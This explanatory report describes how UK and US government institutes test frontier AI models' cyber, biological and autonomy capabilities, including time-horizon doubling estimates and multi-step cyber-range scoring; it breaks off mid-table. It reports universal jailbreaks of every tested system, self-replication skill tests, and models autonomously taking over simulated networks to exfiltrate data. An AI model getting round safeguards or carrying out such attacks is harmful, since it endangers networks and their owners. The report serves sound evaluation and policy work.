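# How governments measure the speed and capability of frontier AI models

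## What government evaluators test, and what they mean by speed

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time, including the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2023, several governments have set up institutes to test these models for abilities that bear on national security, such as breaking into computer networks, helping with biological or chemical weapons, and working for long stretches without human direction. The institutes publish some of their findings, which ministers, security agencies and financial regulators use to judge how large a risk AI poses and how soon. Many of the findings concern speed, which can mean at least five different quantities, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

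### The institutes

The UK government opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Ministers created it without legislation, according to Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) stresses that AISI is not a regulator and depends on voluntary cooperation. Its job is research, and by late 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the first public summary of its two years of testing. The work covers cyber attack, chemistry and biology, the ability to act autonomously, the strength of the protections that companies build around their models, and effects on society such as political persuasion.

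The American counterpart has had three names. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence"; *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes the episode. The unit is now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, according to its NIST page. Trump's order defines Super Intelligence using the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so the new name does not by itself change what the center tests. The evaluations it published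 between mid-2025 and the summer of 2026 carry the name CAISI.

CAISI and AISI both cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, but CAISI also has a competitive role. NIST asks it to compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign models, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. This role helps explain why so many of its published evaluations concern Chinese models.

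The center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). By November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear that politics could alter or mute the findings. NIST still issues guidance documents and is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about how to measure what people can do with a model's help. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to put the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

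Both institutes belong to an international network that began in 2024 with the United States as chair. Its other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the network announced that it would drop "AI Safety Institutes" from its title and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. It works on shared methods and runs no licensing scheme. Rost considered the network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal" after the United States pulled back from joint testing. That may understate cooperation between the two largest testers, AISI and CAISI, which published a joint assessment of the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026.

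### How they get the models

Government institutes can test open-weight models without permission because anyone can download the parameters. To test closed models, they depend on voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI's predecessor announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These provide for tests before and after a model's release and for work in classified settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Experts from other agencies can take part. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. A June 2026 executive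 order encourages developers to give the US government 30 days of access to a model before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

AISI has similar partnerships, but they were interrupted in the autumn of 2026, and no British law would have let it insist on access. The White House asked American developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, to make sure the systems were secure before partners received them, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Anthropic had now declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, as Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The administration then reversed itself, a change that The Straits Times' *US reverses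 course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) credits to reporting by the Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count 17 days of interruption and conclude that AISI can no longer take early access for granted.

Developers often give government evaluators a different version of a model from the one customers use. Released models have safeguards, including training to refuse harmful requests, filters on inputs and outputs, and account monitoring. NIST states that developers "frequently" give CAISI versions with these safeguards reduced or removed. Some of the versions AISI receives also have different safeguards from the public ones. Evaluators test these versions because if a model refuses to attack a test server, they can't tell whether it could have done so.

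Testing a model without safeguards shows roughly what a determined attacker could get from it, even though ordinary users only have access to the protected version. The AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that defeat the safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested by late 2025. The answers it extracted this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. But some systems took much more effort to jailbreak than others. For biological misuse, an expert needed ten minutes to jailbreak one system and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. Evaluators therefore need to measure the strength of the safeguards separately.

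The tested model can also differ from the public one. Testers receive a checkpoint, which is one saved version of a model, and the developer may keep changing the model before or after release.

### One test from start to finish

Cyber tests show the procedure most clearly. Evaluators first build a task. In the "capture the flag" format, they set up a computer with a weakness and hide a flag, a short string of text, where only a successful attacker could read it. They grade the task by the experience a person would need to complete it. AISI's scale runs from technical non-expert through apprentice (one to three years in the field) and practitioner (three to ten years) to expert (ten or more). Specialists also estimate how long the task would take an expert.

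A language model on its own only produces text, so the evaluators put it inside a scaffold, software that gives the model instructions and tools, typically a command line. The scaffold runs each command the model writes and returns the output, which the model uses to write the next command. AISI built a free toolkit for this kind of testing, called Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes now use it.

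Each attempt from a fresh start is a run. It ends when the model submits the flag, gives up or uses up its token budget. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and the budget limits how many the model may process per run. In one AISI experiment the limit was 2.5 million. Software compares the submitted text with the true flag and marks the run as a pass or a fail.

Models behave a little differently on each run, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) normally runs each model ten times on each task. A model that passes three of the ten runs has a success rate of 0.3 for that task, and its score is the average of its rates over all the tasks. AISI calculates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the task rates by the square root of the number of tasks. For example, a model with rates of 1.0, 0.8, 0.3 and 0 on four tasks scores about 53%, with a standard error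 of about 23 percentage points. Most of that error comes from differences between the tasks, so adding tasks would reduce it, but running each task a hundred times instead of ten would barely help.

An attacker who can make several attempts is more likely to get in than the average success rate for a single run suggests. If each run has a 0.3 chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of ten runs succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. That figure may not be relevant for a defended network, where the first failed attempt could alert the defenders.

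Some tasks, such as writing a laboratory protocol (the instructions for an experiment), have no flag to find. AISI has language models grade these protocols from 1 to 10 against a rubric, where a score below five means that the protocol lacks something essential. Scientists then tried selected protocols in a real laboratory to check whether the scores were reliable. These scores are weaker evidence than a matching string of text, and AISI lists the quality of automatic graders as a continuing concern.

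A model's score depends on its scaffold and budget as well as the model itself. When staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model, without changing the model, its success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unimproved one used. AISI warns that its results may understate what models can do, because it does not always build a special scaffold or let the model compute for as long as would be useful.

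### Five quantities called speed

The figure that government reports give most often is the time an expert would need to complete a task. For example, AISI writes that by mid-2025 models could complete software tasks of an hour or more in over 40% of attempts. The hour refers to how long a human expert would take. It measures the task's difficulty and would be the same whether the model finished in two minutes or took all night.

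Elapsed time is how long the model itself takes by the clock, which a defender facing a live attack would want to know. For laboratory work, the AI Security Institute reports that models write in seconds a protocol that takes an expert several hours. Token use and cost are separate from elapsed time. A model can finish sooner on faster hardware without using fewer tokens, and running ten copies at once can shorten the wait while multiplying the cost.

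To measure how fast capability grows from one model to the next, evaluators need test results from models released over months or years. They usually express the rate as a doubling time, which is how long it takes for the length of task that the best models can complete, measured in expert hours, to double. The AI Security Institute (AISI) put the doubling time at roughly eight months for cyber tasks in its 2025 report. Its 2026 post on autonomous cyber capability, in *Updates on AISI's work*, reports that the length is doubling "every few months" and that the pace is increasing. The summary of the 2025 report describes "performance" as doubling every eight months, but this refers to task length, not success rates, which cannot keep doubling because they stop at 100%.

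The last kind of speed is the time a person saves with a model's help, which is one form of what evaluators call uplift. The AI Security Institute suggests that AI assistance might cut the design of a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from weeks to days. Uplift can also be measured by whether people succeed, regardless of how long they take. In another of the institute's studies, people without scientific training who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol compared with people who had only the internet.

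A hypothetical task shows how much the five can differ. Suppose evaluators ask two models to break into the payroll server of a small simulated company, and specialists estimate that an expert would need eight hours. Model A was released in January and model B in July.

| Quantity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Time an expert would need | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Successful runs | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
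| Elapsed time per run | 40 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Tokens and cost per run | 1.5 million, $6 | 6 million, $24 |
| Length of task passed half the time, across all tasks | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| Time an analyst needs with the model's help (8 hours alone) | 7 hours | 5 hours |

Both models have completed an eight-hour task in far less than eight hours. Capability doubled in six months, but each run with B takes two and a half times as long as with A and costs four times as much. If failed runs last as long as successful ones, someone who repeats the attempt until it works would wait 200 minutes on average with either model, and would pay about $30 with A and $48 with B. The analyst saves one hour with A and three with B, rather than all eight, because she has to read and check the model's output and redo the parts that are wrong.

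If the evaluators had capped every run at 2.5 million tokens, A's result would have been the same. B, the newer model, needs about 6 million tokens, so it would have run out every time, scored zero, and looked less capable than A. Real cases are less stark, but the AI Security Institute reported in mid-2026 that raising the cap changes how capable models appear, how hard a task they can solve, and how fast the frontier seems to move.

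## Time horizons: measuring tasks by the hours an expert would need

AISI's main figure for the pace of progress in cyber attack is a doubling time, derived from a measure called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that the model completes with a stated probability. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, given 2.5 million tokens per task. The estimate applies to tasks that resemble those in AISI's own test collection, its narrow cyber suite. Different tasks, a different token cap or a different success rate would have given a different time horizon, in some cases one several times longer.

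### The tasks and the experts' times

The narrow cyber suite is a set of tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI calls the suite narrow because each task tests a particular skill in a self-contained setup, such as web exploitation, cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). By July 2026 the suite had 96 tasks, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and AISI used 70 of them for comparisons with older models. Of those 70, 18 are for technical non-experts, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts, so about six in ten are from the two easier tiers.

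The time horizon is based only on hours, not on these tiers. A task that requires rare knowledge but little work could rank as expert-level and still count as short.

AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate how long the others would take. METR, the Berkeley research non-profit that invented the method, has described its timing in more detail. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the models and asks them to finish as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. If one person needs 30 minutes and another two hours, the geometric mean is the square root of 30 × 120, or 60 minutes, whereas the ordinary average is 75. Failed attempts don't count, and in METR's first study people succeeded in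 only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. If slow workers tend to give up, the recorded times will be somewhat too short.

The models then attempt every task several times, and each run stops at 2.5 million tokens. AISI acknowledges that this low cap and its simple scaffold understate what models can do. It keeps both so that old and new models face the same conditions, and because without the cap the best models pass too many tasks for AISI to calculate their horizons. By contrast, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports runs of up to 50 million tokens on practitioner and expert tasks, so a success rate from those runs isn't comparable with a time horizon.

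### From pass rates to a horizon

METR set out the method in March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks that take people anything from a second to 30 hours. One of the shortest is to pick the shell script out of four file names. One of the longest, at eight hours, is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Models succeeded less often as the human time went up, and for each model the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to its results. One way to write the curve is

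P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b·log₂ t)))

Here t is the time an expert needs, in minutes. The number a is larger for more capable models, and b sets how quickly success falls off each time the task length doubles. A computer searches for the values of a and b that make the observed passes and failures most probable. To find the horizon at a chosen probability p, set P(success) equal to p and rearrange:

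log₂ t = (a − ln(p/(1−p))) / b

At 50% the logarithm is zero, which leaves log₂ t = a/b. A model with b = 1 and a 50% horizon of 64 minutes therefore has a = 6, because 64 is 2⁶. For the 80% horizon, ln(0.8/0.2) is about 1.386, so log₂ t is about 4.614 and t is about 24.5 minutes. On the same curve, the model would pass about 88% of 16-minute tasks and 27% of 128-minute tasks.

The gap between the two horizons depends only on b. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 in its original fits. If that is the slope per doubling of task length, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which agrees with the four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues found.

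The choice of success threshold helps to reconcile two of AISI's figures. In its December 2025 trends report, the AI Security Institute found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had risen from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. That report used a 50% threshold, while the 16-minute horizon for Sonnet 4.5, released in autumn 2025, used an 80% threshold. With a slope of 0.6, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 80 minutes. The report also relied on expert estimates for its task times, and Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest cyber model at the time.

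It is less certain that AISI fits exactly this curve. Its trends report credits METR's method, and its May 2026 post describes the same steps, from calculating success rates across the suite to estimating the length of task a model completes with a given likelihood. But the post gives no formula, and there is more than one reasonable way to fit the curve. METR gives each model its own slope, although its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that using a single slope for all models predicted results on unseen tasks better.

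An 80% horizon of 16 minutes is an average over very different tasks, not an 80% chance of success on every 16-minute task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* illustrates this with OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed every run on about a third, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model may therefore nearly always succeed or nearly always fail at a particular job, such as breaking into one kind of server.

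AISI shows the uncertainty in each horizon with shaded bands, which it calculates using a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws a random set of tasks from the suite, putting each task back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. For each task, it draws runs in the same way. It then fits the curve again and records the horizon. AISI repeats this 1,000 times. The inner band covers the middle half of the resulting horizons, and the outer band covers the middle 95%.

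The confidence intervals can be wide. When METR re-estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon on its enlarged suite, it got 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. The bootstrap accounts only for variation in which tasks are in the suite and how the runs went. It treats the human times as exact and the shape of the curve as correct.

### How fast the horizon grows

AISI estimates the doubling time by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each date. METR does this by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. If the line rises by g doublings a month, the doubling time D is 1/g months, and the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) in a year.

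In November 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a doubling time of eight months, or growth of about 2.8 times a year. In its trends report that December, AISI described the figure as an upper bound, so the true pace may have been faster. The report's other trends also showed improvement, but most are success rates, which don't convert into doubling times. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in late 2023 to 50%, and in 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete even one expert-level task. The success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from below 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. On 11 tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, the best score rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by the summer of 2025.

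By February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 4.7 months, which is growth of about 5.9 times a year. Going from a 16-minute horizon to an eight-hour one takes 4.9 doublings, or 39 months at the older pace and 23 at the newer one.

AISI describes the change from 8 to 4.7 months as an acceleration, but the two figures may cover different periods. The 4.7-month figure covers only the period since late 2024, when reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) appeared. The trends report's chart for the 8-month figure starts in early 2023. If AISI's November estimate used that longer period, much of the change comes from leaving out the slower years. In that case, progress did speed up, but around the end of 2024 rather than over the winter of 2025–26.

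Because the fit uses few models, AISI repeated it leaving out each model in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, equivalent to growth of 7.6 to 5.3 times a year. This suggests that the result doesn't depend heavily on any one model, but it doesn't test the effect of the choice of tasks.

Changing the tasks can matter as much. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The two fits used slightly different sets of models, but most of the change came from revised horizon estimates for models METR had already measured. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

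METR's results are also AISI's main outside comparison. From METR's 80% horizons for software tasks, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. Other groups have tried the method on cyber tasks. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) describes his earlier study, which found a doubling time of about five months but gave models only one attempt per task and relied on AI help for many of the human times. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a later study by Lyptus Research, which found doubling times of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

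| Estimate | Tasks | Period | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | Probably since early 2023 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8× |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9× |
| AISI, from METR's results | Software | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2× |
| METR | Software | Since 2023 | 50% | 131 days | 6.9× |
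| METR | Software | Since 2024 | 50% | 89 days | 17× |
| Lyptus Research, via The Decoder | Cyber | Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3× |
| Lyptus Research, via The Decoder | Cyber | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3× |

The starting date matters more here than the subject of the tasks. Both METR and Lyptus get much faster growth when they drop the earlier years. The different success rates probably matter little. If all models share the same slope b, the 50% and 80% horizons differ by a constant factor and double at the same rate. Kwa and colleagues found nearly identical doubling times for the two, 207 and 204 days. It is harder to judge how much the agreement between AISI and METR should count. They use different tasks and different experts, which gives the agreement some weight. But METR's suite includes some cyber tasks, and both test many of the same models with the same method,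 so a flaw in the method could affect both.

In the spring of 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both came out well above the 4.7-month and eight-month trend lines. AISI said it was unclear whether the results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

No later official estimate has settled the question. The AI Security Institute's posts up to late October 2026 give no new doubling time, although the institute had by then studied the behaviour of newer models such as Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. METR's chart ends with its May 2026 entry for Claude Mythos, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), written in October, treats that entry as the end of the series. The published trend therefore covers models only up to about April 2026, partly because of the test suites themselves.

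### Six long tasks

The longest task in AISI's narrow suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview passed all six on every attempt within the 2.5 million token cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

Estimating a time horizon from a logistic curve requires some failed tasks. If a model passes nearly everything, longer and longer horizons fit the results about equally well, so the data can't put an upper limit on the estimate. That is why AISI's error bands for these two models extend so far upwards. METR had the same problem, and when it added Mythos Preview to its chart, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

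Six tasks would be a very small sample even without this saturation. A model that could reliably solve 80% of all possible eight-hour cyber tasks, and none of the others, would have about a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of passing six that AISI picked at random. A perfect score on the long tasks could therefore come from a model that almost never fails at that length or from one that fails a fifth of such tasks.

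Because the long tasks yield so little information, results on short tasks have a disproportionate influence on the estimated horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours on METR's software tasks. As an experiment, METR changed all the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes and fitted the curve again. The edited results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell to nine hours, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the original curve slope more gently, which lengthened the 50% horizon. Across the reasonable alternatives that METR tried, 50% horizons for recent models dropped by up to 35%, and 80% horizons rose by up to 100%. AISI's choice of 80% doesn't avoid this problem, though for the recent models METR measured, the standard curve mostly underestimates the 80% horizon.

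The cap lowers AISI's horizons too. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens, so a fixed cap reduces performance most on long tasks. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so the cap probably also makes progress look slower.

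### Human time and difficulty for a model

Human completion times are noisy even when they are measured directly. METR compared repeated timings of the same tasks and found that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of the task's true length. For estimates, the factor is about four. Nguyen and Fithian report that only 29% of METR's tasks rely on an expert's estimate, while the share for AISI is close to two-thirds. The two differ less on long tasks. AISI has few timings for its six longest tasks, and METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

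Noise of this kind biases the results, because the tasks with the longest recorded times tend to be ones whose length somebody overestimated. METR suspects this inflates the 50% horizons of the best models. Its rough correction lowers them by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The correction raises 80% horizons by perhaps 20%.

Errors in the human times distort the doubling time when they are proportionally larger or smaller for longer tasks. If every time were too long by the same factor, correcting them would shrink each horizon by that factor and leave the growth rate the same. But suppose the experts are right about 15-minute tasks and give eight hours for tasks that really take four. Going from 15 minutes to eight hours would look like five doublings but really be four, so a measured doubling time of 4.7 months should be about 5.9. Horizons would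 still grow about fourfold a year. Kwa and colleagues reason similarly when they put more trust in the slope of their trend than in any single model's horizon.

The measured times also depend on who does the tasks. When METR gave people repair jobs from its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. METR therefore suggests reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. If AISI's experts were also new to their tasks, an attacker who had already studied the target might need much less than the stated time.

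A deeper problem is that a task can take a person a long time without being hard for a model. Mythos Preview passed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, yet in April it had succeeded on only 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks with a budget twenty times larger. AISI received a newer and stronger checkpoint in between, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, the longest tasks in the suite do not seem to be the hardest for a model.

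Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI, then compared that difficulty with the time it takes a human to do the task. Over most of the range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time, but between 2 and 30 minutes it hardly rises at all. A model that has just mastered three-minute tasks is therefore close to mastering 30-minute ones, whereas the next tenfold step, from 30 minutes to five hours, takes a much larger improvement.

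That finding could apply to AISI's trend, because Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon falls in the middle of the flat stretch. If the cyber suite has a similar stretch, a modest gain in ability would produce an unusually large gain in horizon for models crossing it, and some of the fast growth since late 2024 would come from the scale. No one has published the same analysis for AISI's tasks, so this is only a possibility. It would not account for the success of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on tasks of eight hours and more. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that METR's horizons have grown exponentially.

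Extending the trend into the future is less certain. Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential curve fitted their data clearly better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The later forum post *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to the newer data and finds that they match the past equally well but give very different forecasts. AISI describes its own exponential as neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

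### Why AISI uses the measure anyway

AISI concedes most of these points. Its May 2026 post calls time horizons inexact predictors of performance and notes that models struggle with some tasks people do quickly. AISI uses time horizons because they measure autonomy on a scale that can show a trend. Success rates are bad for showing trends because once models pass nearly every task, evaluators need a harder test, and its percentages can't be compared with the old ones. Using human time as a common scale, METR could put GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, on the same chart as a 2025 model with a horizon of nearly two hours.

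AISI also thinks human baselines measure difficulty more objectively than the alternatives. One alternative is to estimate difficulty from the models' own results, as the research group Epoch AI does in an index that combines many benchmarks. This avoids the problem of timing humans, but the resulting score has no everyday unit, so a minister who hears that the index has risen by ten points learns little about what a model can now do.

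These are good reasons to use the measure as AISI intends, to help governments prepare. The difference between doubling times of 4.1 and 5.0 months hardly matters for that purpose. In every recent estimate, the horizon doubles in less than half a year, and the true doubling time could be years only if the known errors were large and all in the same direction. The horizons of individual models are much less certain, especially for the strongest models, because the suite can only show that their horizons are beyond its range. AISI says it is developing harder tests. It already has longer exercises in its two cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish, but it leaves them out of the horizon estimates because two are too few to fit a curve.

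## The Last Ones and Cooling Tower: scoring attacks step by step

AISI uses two cyber ranges to test whether a model can carry out an attack from beginning to end, which its narrow tasks can't test. The Last Ones simulates a company network, and taking it over requires 32 steps. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, which runs machinery in a plant, and has seven steps. Until April 2026 no model had completed either range in AISI's tests, but by May one model had completed both.

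### The two networks

The Last Ones has about 20 machines on four subnets, or separate sections of a network. The model starts with a foothold inside the network, so the exercise doesn't test whether it could break in from the internet. Its goal is to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The model has to find out what is on the network, gain control of one machine after another and keep its access. SpecterOps, a security company, helped AISI design and build the ranges, according to the company's *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

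Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete The Last Ones. In April 2026 AISI put the same range at 20 hours without explaining the change. The new estimate makes a completed attack 43% longer when measured in human time, even though the models' performance hasn't changed. Counting the steps a model completes avoids this problem because the count doesn't depend on the time estimate.

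### Why a chain is harder than separate puzzles

A narrow task gives the model one self-contained problem. On a range, the model has to decide for itself what to try next, keep track of what it has found, and notice when an earlier mistake has blocked its progress. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, worked with AISI on the study of the ranges. Its *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on single tasks, such as network analysis, but fail when they have to sequence tasks or fix their own errors. Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate the operational risk. But its observation seems to support the opposite conclusion, because a test that hides these failures would make a model look more dangerous than it is.

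Small failure rates also compound over many steps. Suppose a model has the same probability q of completing each of 32 steps and can't recover from a failure. Its chance of finishing the attack is then q³², which is about 3% when q is 90%, 30% when q is 96.3%, and 60% when q is 98.4%. Two models that evaluators could barely tell apart on single steps might therefore differ by a factor of two in completed attacks. Real steps vary in difficulty and models can retry them, so these figures aren't estimates of any model's reliability. But the arithmetic helps explain how models could go from never finishing an attack to finishing most of the time within a few months.

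AISI gives partial credit for incomplete attacks, because if it counted only completed ones, every model before April 2026 would have scored zero. A run's score is the number of steps, out of 32, that the model completes before it finishes or runs out of tokens. A model's score is the average over its runs. AISI also groups the steps into nine milestones, which are the main stages of the attack. It tells the model whether it has finished, but not how far it has got.

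Each step counts the same, even though some take much longer than others. In the best run that Folkerts and colleagues recorded, a model completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), which would take an expert about 6 of the estimated 14 hours needed for all 32. The completed steps would take an expert 16 minutes each on average, and the remaining ten would take 48 minutes each. Those ten steps would therefore take about 8 hours, longer than the first 22, but add less than half as much to the score.

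Another drawback of scoring a chain is that a model that can't get past step 12 can't show what it could do at step 20. When AISI first tested Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so AISI couldn't conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. The stopping point also doesn't show why a model failed. AISI points out that the model may lack the cyber skill for a particular step, or it may be unable to plan and keep going for so long.

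### From 1.7 steps to a completed attack

Folkerts and colleagues tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per run, GPT-4o, the oldest, completed an average of 1.7 steps on The Last Ones, while Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newest, completed 9.8. Each generation did better than the one before at the same budget. Models improved much less on Cooling Tower. The most recent models were the first to complete any steps reliably, and they averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of the seven steps, with three in the best run.

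Models also got further when they had more tokens. Performance rose log-linearly, which means that each tenfold increase in the budget added about the same number of steps. Raising it from 10 million to 100 million improved scores by up to 59%, and Folkerts and colleagues saw no sign of levelling off. The relationship can be written as

S(N) = S₁₀ + k · log₁₀(N / 10 million)

where S(N) is the average number of steps with N tokens, S₁₀ is the average with 10 million, and k is the number of steps that a tenfold increase adds. For Opus 4.6, S₁₀ is 9.8. AISI later reported an average of 16 steps for this model in runs of up to 100 million tokens, so k is about 6, and each doubling of the budget adds a little under two steps.

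If that line continued, Opus 4.6 would need almost 50 billion tokens to average all 32 steps. Such a run would cost about $40,000, based on AISI's estimate of roughly $85 for a 100-million-token run with this model. The line is not reliable that far beyond the data, but it gives an idea of how much a better model is worth. Two months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, AISI was testing a model that could finish the attack with 100 million tokens.

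That model was Mythos Preview. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt, as many as the best single run in the earlier study. The three completed runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, not far above the average for Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then gave AISI a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. In May AISI reported that this version had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that by the summer four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed it in 1 of 10.

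Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, about the same as Opus 4.6, which never finished in ten attempts. A model that averages 16 or 17 steps may therefore complete the attack occasionally or never, so anyone judging the risk needs both its average and its completion rate.

### What ten runs can establish

A single completed run proves that a model can finish the attack under AISI's conditions. How often it would do so is much harder to know from ten attempts. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result, and a common way to calculate it for small samples is the Wilson formula:

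(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of runs that succeeded, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 3 successes in 10 runs, p is 0.3 and the interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 11% to 60%.

| Model | Range | Completed runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
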